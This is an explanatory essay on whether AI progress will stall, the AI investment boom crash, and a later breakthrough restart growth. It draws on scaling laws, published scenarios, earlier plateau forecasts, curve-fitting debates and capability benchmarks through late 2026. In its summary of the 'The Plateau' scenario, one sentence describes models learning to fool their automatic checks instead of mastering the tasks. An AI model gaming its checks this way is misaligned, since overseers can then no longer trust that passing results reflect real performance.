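# Whether AI progress will stall, the AI bubble burst and a later breakthrough restart it

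## The scenario and what each step of it claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, largely because companies kept spending more money to build bigger systems. One forecast says that this run will break off for a while and later resume. In that forecast the best systems get little better for several years, the stock-market boom that rests on their improvement collapses, the field goes through a lean period, and eventually a new scientific idea gets things moving again. People tend to talk about all this as one event ("the AI bubble bursting"), but it contains four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others:

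1. The plateau: for a period of years, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date) gain little in ability.
2. The crash: investors who had paid for continued improvement lose faith, and both AI share prices and investment in AI fall far and stay down.
3. The slow years: money is scarce and the best models stay roughly where they were.
4. The restart: researchers find a new paradigm, meaning a new basic method for building AI, and progress picks up again.

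Each claim takes the earlier ones for granted, so the full sequence can be no more likely than its weakest step.

### How developers make and improve models

Whether a plateau is coming depends on where the improvement comes from, and at present it comes from three places.

The oldest is pre-training. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it text and other data and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve similar predictions, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The model learns a lot of grammar and facts, and some reasoning, because these help it predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international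 organisations. It describes pre-training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

Companies pay such bills because of what researchers call scaling laws. When developers raise training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) tenfold, performance on many kinds of task improves by a fairly predictable amount. This pattern has held while models grew a millionfold, but nothing guarantees that it will hold for the next tenfold increase. The laws also predict technical scores, which customers may not care about. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

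Better methods add to the effect of more chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the effective compute used to train a frontier model grows 12 to 15 times a year, and a plateau would have to occur despite that growth.

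Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes after pre-training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The program marks the model's attempts, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI first released one in September 2024. The obvious weakness is that the method works only where someone can write a check. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), add that gains from this training seem to carry over to other subjects less well than gains from pre-training.

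The remaining source is inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, including any reasoning beforehand. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube" and invents a justification. A reasoning model checks a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line, and settles on coffee. In an experiment they reproduce, one model also did substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it could compute for longer.

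These sources of improvement can substitute for one another. By early 2026 a growing share of the gains came from work after pre-training, although bigger pre-training runs still helped. So even good evidence that one source is weakening isn't yet evidence of a plateau. A plateau requires either that all of them weaken at around the same time with nothing to replace them, or that the money runs out, since they all need chips.

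### What would count as each claim coming true

There is a fairly good measure for testing the plateau claim. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On software tasks, this doubled roughly every seven months for six years up to 2025. Hobbs and colleagues define a stall as the 2025 figure doubling once more and then staying there, which gives a time horizon of about four hours on software tasks in mid-2030. If the old trend instead continued from October 2025, when their evidence stops, the time horizon would double eight times by mid-2030, growing about 250-fold. Twofold and 250-fold growth are far enough apart that the forecast can be checked against what happens.

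Slower progress would not be enough to count as a stall. In the same paper, a scenario in which every doubling takes 30% longer still ends with AI doing two-day software tasks in 2030. "Slow Burn", a scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, also describes a slowdown. Many people who say they expect a plateau probably mean a slowdown like this, which would affect investors quite differently from a stall.

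The forecast is harder to score if progress is uneven. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which models keep getting better at coding and mathematics while most other abilities stop improving, and they count this as stalled progress. That seems to make the forecast too easy to fulfil. Staff at AI companies already use coding models to build the next models, so a system that kept improving at software would also keep improving at a good part of AI research.

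To count as the crash in this scenario, a fall in both share prices and investment must be large and lasting. A steep drop that reverses within months does not count, and a long slump in shares does not count if companies keep building data centres at the old rate. The cause matters too, since the scenario has investors selling because the technology has stopped improving. If they sell because interest rates went up, the crash does not support the first claim, that progress has stalled. A crash also does not prove that there was a bubble, meaning asset prices far above what the assets' later earnings will justify, because prices can also fall too far.

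In this scenario, investment and the rate at which the best models improve must both stay low for at least a couple of years. Use of AI could keep spreading during that time, as internet use did after the dot-com bust, and the published scenarios below all assume it would. Similar periods in the 1970s and around 1990 are called AI winters.

The restart is the vaguest of the four claims, because people disagree about what makes an idea new. Renewed investor confidence or cheaper chips wouldn't qualify. Hobbs and colleagues give two examples of innovations big enough to prevent a plateau, which are the transformer (the 2017 network design that current language models use) and reasoning models. If reasoning models count, the most recent innovation of that size arrived in 2024, in the middle of a boom, with no crash or winter before it, so the restart could easily come before anybody has noticed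 the plateau. If only something on the scale of the transformer counts, such ideas are much rarer and a long wait is more plausible.

### The published versions

The OECD paper sets out four classes of scenario for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce them as all plausible. In "Progress stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They do hours of human work quickly, but they still make things up, lose the thread on long tasks and need people to supply context and check results. Several causes could lead there:

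- larger training runs and more reasoning training stop paying off;
- developers can't get enough chips, data or other inputs;
- no innovation on the scale of the transformer turns up;
- investment drops sharply, or public caution or government policy holds development back.

The last of these reverses the order of the four-step forecast, because the loss of faith causes the plateau. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the spending fails to produce revenue, companies cut back, the fivefold annual growth in training compute slows, and capability gains then have to come mostly from better algorithms. If a crash and a plateau occur close together, observers will need to work out which came first.

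Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. They call a scenario plausible when the evidence is too weak to rule it out, and they also apply the term to a variant with superintelligence. When they asked nine specialists what they expected for 2030, the answers matched "slows" and "continues", though some thought a halt was plausible too. Their arguments against a stall are that past rates make some useful algorithmic innovation likely within five years, and that scaling would still bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Both points favour a slowdown over a halt. Frontier models had already gone past four-hour software tasks by late 2026, so the stall did not begin on the scenario's original dates. It could still begin later, since the paper allows for rapid progress up to 2027 and a plateau after that.

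Their historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, which got steadily faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. This is a good example of a technical plateau, but air travel kept growing for decades at that speed, so it doesn't show a plateau ruining an industry.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a fuller story called "The Plateau". Developers use up the good data on the internet, and artificial data is expensive and ineffective. Reinforcement learning works in narrow areas, but each area needs its own automatic check, and models learn to fool the checks instead of mastering the tasks. Meanwhile, a trade war and a weak economy make it hard to fund new data centres. By late 2026 progress has flattened. In early 2027 a fictional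 company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model and a new mix of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning.

The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the run yields only modest gains, FrontierAI's chief executive makes an unguarded remark about an "AI winter", and AI shares plunge. Funding rounds collapse and many start-ups close, but the largest firms survive and people keep using the tools they have. Practical products begin to draw investors back during 2028. In the second, the run succeeds, the new system works reliably over much longer tasks, and shares in the leading chipmaker jump 20%.

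Neither ending contains the whole four-step sequence. The first has the plateau, the crash and a slow period of about a year, but the industry then recovers through better business, without a scientific breakthrough. The second has a plateau and a restart with no market crash between them. Its new idea combines two existing methods with much more compute, which is arguably an improvement of the present paradigm. The story's technical events also have not happened on schedule, since frontier models were still improving quickly in the real late 2026.

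Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, states the link between the first two claims most directly. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes Bengio telling The Guardian in January 2026 that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning some unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution. If that happened, Bengio said, it could cause a real financial crash, because many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. He also called stalling "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely, which people who quote him often leave out.

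Bengio was also one of the nine specialists the OECD team interviewed, and the report he chairs helped shape the OECD scenarios and then reprinted them, so these are not three independent sources. Informal forecasts, such as the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis's 2025 "bear case", come closer to the full sequence than any of the institutional ones.

### A crash without a plateau, and a plateau without a crash

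Two other forecasts sound much like this one, and arguments for them often pass as arguments for it.

The AI market could crash while the technology keeps improving. Investors can overpay for something that works because they get the timing wrong, back the wrong companies, or see the profits go to customers. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all of whom have a lot at stake, among those who acknowledge a bubble and remain optimistic about AI's advance. Even strong evidence of overpricing is therefore very little help in predicting whether capabilities will flatten.

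AI progress could also stall while the market holds up. Hobbs and colleagues give this possibility one sentence, saying that a technical stall "could coincide with high investment". Whether it could last depends on what the investors were buying. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, whom Landymore quotes, thinks that only artificial general intelligence, a system that thinks at or above the human level, could justify the spending now proposed for the next decade. If Cahn is right, a plateau would bring current prices down. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He argues that the sums, though large, are comparable with the roughly $600 billion the oil and gas industry spends each year, and that today's kind of AI is enough to remake advertising, search and software. On his view, companies could spend a plateau putting existing models to work, and shareholders might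 do quite well.

As of December 2026, frontier models are still improving quickly, but AI shares have dropped hard enough to put the Nasdaq briefly 20% below its recent high. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) linked the slide to rising interest rates and doubts about whether the spending will pay off. If the slide becomes a lasting crash, it will have come before any plateau in AI progress, and the open question will be whether the loss of money then causes one.

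## Earlier predictions of a plateau and what they teach

About once a year since 2022, someone has announced that AI progress is levelling off or soon will, but frontier models have kept improving each time. That record, which people now cite to dismiss new forecasts of a plateau, is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the predictions were half right and the others failed for reasons that have little bearing on the next one.

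### Gary Marcus's "wall"

The word "wall" entered the debate through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. The magazine Nautilus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was probably the best-known language model. Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He also argued that these laws could stop holding, like Moore's law, the long run of improvement in computer chips.

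Marcus thought this might already be happening. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models larger than GPT-3 and found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had also tested GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

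A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable, and many people concluded that Marcus had been wrong. But in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a June 2022 exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, Marcus had defended a narrower claim than his essay's headline. He accepted that language models had some room to improve, and said the "wall" referred to the abilities that were not improving with size. He gave a 90% chance that artificial general intelligence would require a new paradigm, and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the answer. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described his original 2022 essay as being about why scaling would not produce general intelligence. That is a milder claim than the essay's suggestion that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns.

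Marcus also proposed a test, promising to post a video admitting the mistake if a future "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody can run that test now, because developers stopped making models that were only bigger. They added reinforcement learning and let models write and run code, which is a kind of symbol manipulation. Marcus can therefore claim some credit for saying that scaling alone would not be enough. But developers made these additions without a pause in progress, so the essay was a bad forecast if read as predicting a plateau.

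### The disappointing training runs of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. The journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed the claims in The Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI employees said that its new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. They and other researchers blamed a shortage of good data, and artificial data that made the new model too much like the old ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had plateaued.

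The reports seem to have been broadly accurate. OpenAI released Orion in early 2025 as GPT-4.5 and later discontinued it. The conclusions people drew from the reports were much shakier. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, warned at the time that an unreleased model could mean several things. The new models might be little better, but the developers might also have hit engineering faults in very large training runs, or still be adjusting the results. They also distrusted the sudden change of view among insiders. Sutskever had needed investors to believe in scale while he was at OpenAI, but by late 2024 he was running a start-up with far less money than its rivals and needed investors to believe that scale was no longer enough.

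OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the reports came out. Lovely saw that it might get around the problem, but doubted that it would make economic sense. OpenAI's chart of o1's results showed that each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute, so the best answers might cost more than a human expert's. Lovely expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years. On METR's measure, progress on software tasks has been faster since 2024 than before.

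Narayanan and colleagues did better at predicting what would follow. They expected quick gains in mathematics and code, where right answers are easy to recognise, and little in writing or translation. They also noted that reasoning models worked poorly as agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. On their test of reproducing published research from its code, an agent built on the ordinary model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%, while one built on the reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%. This looked fixable to them because, as far as they knew, nobody had yet trained reasoning models with feedback from code execution or web searches. Developers later trained models this way, and agents improved greatly.

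### The "bear case" and GPT-5

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) is harder to dismiss because it already took reasoning models into account. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for particular jobs that would fail on anything unfamiliar. Pre-training would keep producing gains, and Ruthenis expressly declined to say it would "plateau", but the gains would have less and less to do with general intelligence. Somebody would eventually find a different approach to AI, "probably in 2030s", which might be a small change to existing designs, something wholly new, or anything in between. Ruthenis expected that approach to be extremely dangerous. The essay predicts a plateau of sorts and a restart, but gives no date for a crash. Ruthenis thought the companies had the money and the motive to keep up the excitement for a very long time.

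Two of the essay's predictions could be tested fairly soon. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Ruthenis also doubted that mathematics would be "solved" through longer reasoning, but admitted having no idea what would follow if it were, and said that it might invalidate the other predictions. AI has since gone much further in mathematics than the essay expected, so on Ruthenis's own terms the rest of the forecast needs rethinking. It is still an open question whether the present methods will reach general intelligence, as the essay claimed they would not.

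GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and disappointed many people who had hoped for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some took the lack of such a jump as the start of a plateau, but METR's measurements were in line with the long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists its original time-horizon estimates of 94 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5. That is growth of about 47% in 113 days, equivalent to doubling in a little under seven months. METR's revised task set later gave a faster rate.

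The disappointment probably had a lot to do with how OpenAI numbered and timed its releases. GPT-5 was an enormous advance over GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023. But users had received that advance gradually over several releases, and they compared GPT-5 with o3, which they already had. GPT-5 also didn't test what pre-training could do with a hundred times more compute. Ruthenis had predicted, fairly accurately, that OpenAI would give the name to a combination of its existing products.

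### The S-curve paper

In February 2026 three University of Pennsylvania researchers published a statistical case for a plateau, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They reanalysed METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential curve, on which ability doubles at regular intervals forever. It had also tried an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends at a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling, and had reported that the midpoint lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the newer data and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

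They then built a second model that gives base ability and reasoning ability an S-curve each:

time horizon = γ1 · B(d) · (1 + γ2 · R(d))

Here d is a model's release date, B is the S-curve for what a model can do without reasoning, and R is the S-curve for reasoning, which is omitted for models that don't reason. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each part contributes. The formula multiplies the parts because reasoning is useless without a decent base model and makes a good one much better. Fitting the formula to models' successes and failures on METR's tasks put the midpoint for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

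The paper's best idea is a theorem about technologies that mature one after another. If their S-curves multiply, total ability can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes off as an old one flattens. Growth stops soon after the last technology passes its midpoint. On this account, extending METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart means assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming. However, in the simplified version that Ge and colleagues prove results about, the percentage growth rate falls steadily throughout. That decline did not appear in METR's data, where the doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period but 131 days counting only from 2023. This doesn't contradict the fitted version, which has more freedom.

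The evidence that the S-curves fit better is weak, as Ge and colleagues largely concede. They scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. They also measured fit by squared error in minutes. A five-minute error is negligible for GPT-5 but roughly as large as GPT-4's entire time horizon. Squared error treats these the same, so the last few models almost entirely determine which curve scores better. The reasoning curve rests on about half a dozen models released over 14 months. Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a definitive rebuttal, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

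The next estimates were above the ceiling that the S-curves implied. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 that July, so a midpoint in early June implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out days after the newest model in the paper's data, already had an estimate of 289 minutes, although the uncertainty ran from 110 to 1,268. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes.

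That last number is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR was running short of sufficiently difficult tasks, which made the estimate sensitive to small decisions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lowered recent estimates by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by about 30% more. METR had also changed its task set, which raised some scores. Even so, bringing the Opus 4.6 estimate back down to 200 minutes requires combining several of these corrections.

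The two-part forecast did no better. It matched METR's exponential for early 2026, and Opus 4.6 exceeded both. It also predicted a plateau starting in the second half of the year, but frontier models were still improving quickly then. People who expected fast progress also underestimated it. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

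Anyone who fits curves to time horizons faces a separate problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and compared that with how long they take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But the shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of measure, so a bend in it need not mean that AI ability has started to improve faster or slower.

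### Why early data cannot show where an S-curve flattens

Better statistics would not have rescued the forecast, because the information it needed was probably not in the data. The standard S-curve, called a logistic curve, is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 makes almost no difference and the formula becomes

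y(t) ≈ (L · e^(−k·t0)) · e^(kt)

This is exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line's slope gives k, but its height gives only the product L · e^(−k·t0), which any number of pairs of L and t0 can produce. Doubling the ceiling L and moving the midpoint t0 one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, the same early points also fit a curve with a ceiling a thousand times higher and a midpoint only about six years later.

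The bend in a logistic curve is hard to detect early. The curve falls short of the matching exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% too low at 5% of the ceiling and 50% too low at the midpoint. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a shortfall in one model's score doesn't stand out from the noise until around the midpoint. Having many models helps, but the benefit is limited because they all attempt the same tasks and share some errors.

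Other fields have also had trouble estimating a ceiling from early growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) includes a test on simulated measurements of spheroids, small balls of growing cells. The first five days of data showed only that the final size would be larger than the sizes already seen. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem can be worse, because growth may be perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow. In that case, even unlimited perfect early measurements would contain no information about the ceiling.

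Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to be wrong because their midpoints drift towards the date of the forecast. They give "peak oil" as an example. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert's forecasts of 1956, analysts have repeatedly predicted that world oil production would soon peak, but it has kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. The midpoints that Ge and colleagues found fit this pattern rather well, with one falling eight months before their paper appeared and another four months after.

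None of this is evidence that exponential growth will continue. Early data can't show whether a ceiling is near, so METR's chart alone gives no grounds for saying that the trend will last until 2030. Predicting where a curve will flatten requires studying what drives it. For example, an engineer can calculate the top speed of a ramjet, and an epidemiologist can count the people who haven't yet caught a disease.

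### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the S-curve paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when somebody is analysing it. Official forecasters wrongly predicted for years that the growth of solar power would level off, and United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to steady.

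Alexander agrees that it is best to understand the process behind a trend. For people who don't, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If the sign says 100,000 years, it would be an odd coincidence to arrive just in time. As a formula, the chance that a trend lasts at least s more years, given that it has lasted t years, is

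P = (t / (t + s))^a

The exponent a sets how quickly the odds fall. Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, so t was 7. With s = 2 and a = 1, the chance of the trend lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. That 22% covers any change in the trend, whether progress plateaus, slows down or speeds up.

Alexander says that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, which could refer to the median or the mean. With a = 1, seven years is the median, so the trend has an even chance of lasting longer. The mean is infinite, because very long survival remains likely enough to raise the average without limit. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to signals from possible alien civilisations, defines the law by the mean instead, which requires a to be greater than 1. The mean remaining life is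 then t/(a − 1), so a has to be 2 for the mean to equal the present age. With a = 2, the chance of the trend ending within two years is 40%.

The starting date matters even more. The table gives the chance of the trend ending within two years of May 2026.

| Trend counted from | Age in years | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough, 2012 | 14 | 13% | 23% |
| The era of scaling, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
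| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 55% | 79% |

Ge and colleagues would probably look at the last row, since they think reasoning accounts for most of the recent progress. Lindy's law doesn't help anyone choose between the rows.

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that technological trends end according to this formula. Alexander partly concedes this, writing of the assumed distribution, "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know". The physicist Carlton Caves spent years criticising the same formula, also known as Gott's rule after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) shows that the usual derivations are faulty. When something's age is known, the formula is right only if one starts with a particular assumption about lifespans, and that assumption makes sense only when the thing has no identifiable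 time scales.

Caves tested the rule with dogs. It gives any dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, and all six dogs died early enough that Caves would have won. Anybody who knows roughly how long dogs live can make better predictions than the rule does. An earlier paper by Caves, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, explains that the rule's apparent successes prove little because the ranges it predicts are so wide. For example, it predicted with 95% confidence that the musical *Cats* would run for between another 100 days and another 415 years.

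AI is an intermediate case. Nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new methods, and Lindy's law may be as good a guide to that as any. But data centres take a known number of years to build, and companies have budgets they can't exceed, so we know some of the time scales. The law is most useful here as a check on people who are certain that the end is close. They need a reason, and "all exponentials flatten" isn't a reason to expect the end soon. The 22% deserves little weight as an estimate of when the trend will end.

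### What a run of false alarms proves

The record of earlier predictions discredits some arguments for a plateau. Disappointing results from one kind of training are weak evidence of an overall slowdown when developers can turn to other kinds. Users' impressions of a new release depend heavily on what they were using the month before. An S-curve fitted to early data puts the plateau near the present almost regardless of where it really is. A forecast of a plateau in 2027 based on any of these arguments deserves scepticism.

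These failed predictions are much weaker evidence that no plateau is coming. They were not all independent, because the reports of late 2024, the bear case and the pessimism over GPT-5 drew on the same observation, that bigger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains. The five predictions therefore amount to perhaps three independent ones. And if somebody predicts a plateau every year whatever happens, a trend that is about to end will have as many false alarms as one that will run for decades. In that case, the failures add almost nothing to the fact that progress has lasted this long.

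The alarms failed because developers kept finding new sources of gains. When larger pre-training runs began to disappoint, they had reasoning models ready, and then found ways to train them as agents. Alexander's later post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024 among the landmarks on the way to current models. That rate of discovery makes another one soon more likely, but no scaling law guarantees it. Ge and colleagues reached the same point from the sceptical side. Their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning is coming, and they say that only knowledge of the field, not the curve, can settle that.

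## Whether AI progress is slowing, as measured to late 2026

The main public measures of AI ability showed no slowdown up to November 2026, and the broadest of them had just jumped. This more or less rules out a plateau having begun by then. The implications for the next few years are less clear, because nearly all the good measurements are of tasks that a computer can mark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

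No single test can follow AI over several years. Old models score close to zero on hard tests, new models score close to 100% on easy ones, and in both cases the differences between models disappear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gets round this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its basic formula gives the chance P that a model answers a question correctly:

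P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

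The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The table lists some of the models that held the record.

| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
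| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The best score hardly moved in the first year of the record. If a plateau means a year without a clearly better model, there had been one by early 2024. But other developers were improving quickly during that year. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored seven points higher less than eight months later. OpenAI was still revising GPT-4 and had not yet replaced it, and the version it released in June 2023 scored only 121.9. So the year seems to have been flat mostly because one company got far ahead and then took a long time over its next model. It may also have been less flat than it looks, since the 90% range for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

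Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and their line starts nearly 5 points higher.

The summer of 2026 could easily have produced another false alarm about a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June, and no model had beaten it in the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July and scored about a point lower. By late August the record was two and a half points below the trend line. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, projected 168 for that week, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2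 was at the very top of the range. Within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, as Epoch AI reported on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so the jump is less likely to have been a quirk of one model.

Small differences on this scale don't mean much. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 in one of its published datasets and 153.3 in another. But a rise of more than 11 points in five months is far larger than these revisions.

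The spacing of the ECI's scale is also partly arbitrary, a weakness it shares with time horizons. The essay *General capability* compares capability scales with thermometers. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, so it makes sense to ask whether warming is speeding up. Nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on a capability scale is as much progress as going from 160 to 170. Stretching the upper part of the scale and squeezing the lower part would keep the models in the same order but turn a steady climb into an accelerating one. This matters less for a plateau, because if the best models stop improving altogether, stretching the scale can't make them appear to improve.

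### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI has looked for a change of pace more than once. In an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons rose by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, is a more careful test. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
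- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers tried eight curves on each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The other six, which fell between these, were a line with at most one bend, a pair of lines for models with and without reasoning, and four curves that steepen at different rates.

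They then tested how well each curve forecast later results, which the S-curve paper had not done. They fitted each curve to the early models only and measured its error in predicting the models of the following six months. They repeated this, adding one data point each time, until they ran out of data.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves forecast nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish exactly how fast progress is now. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models attempting WeirdML get five tries at submitting working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests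 that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like this. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

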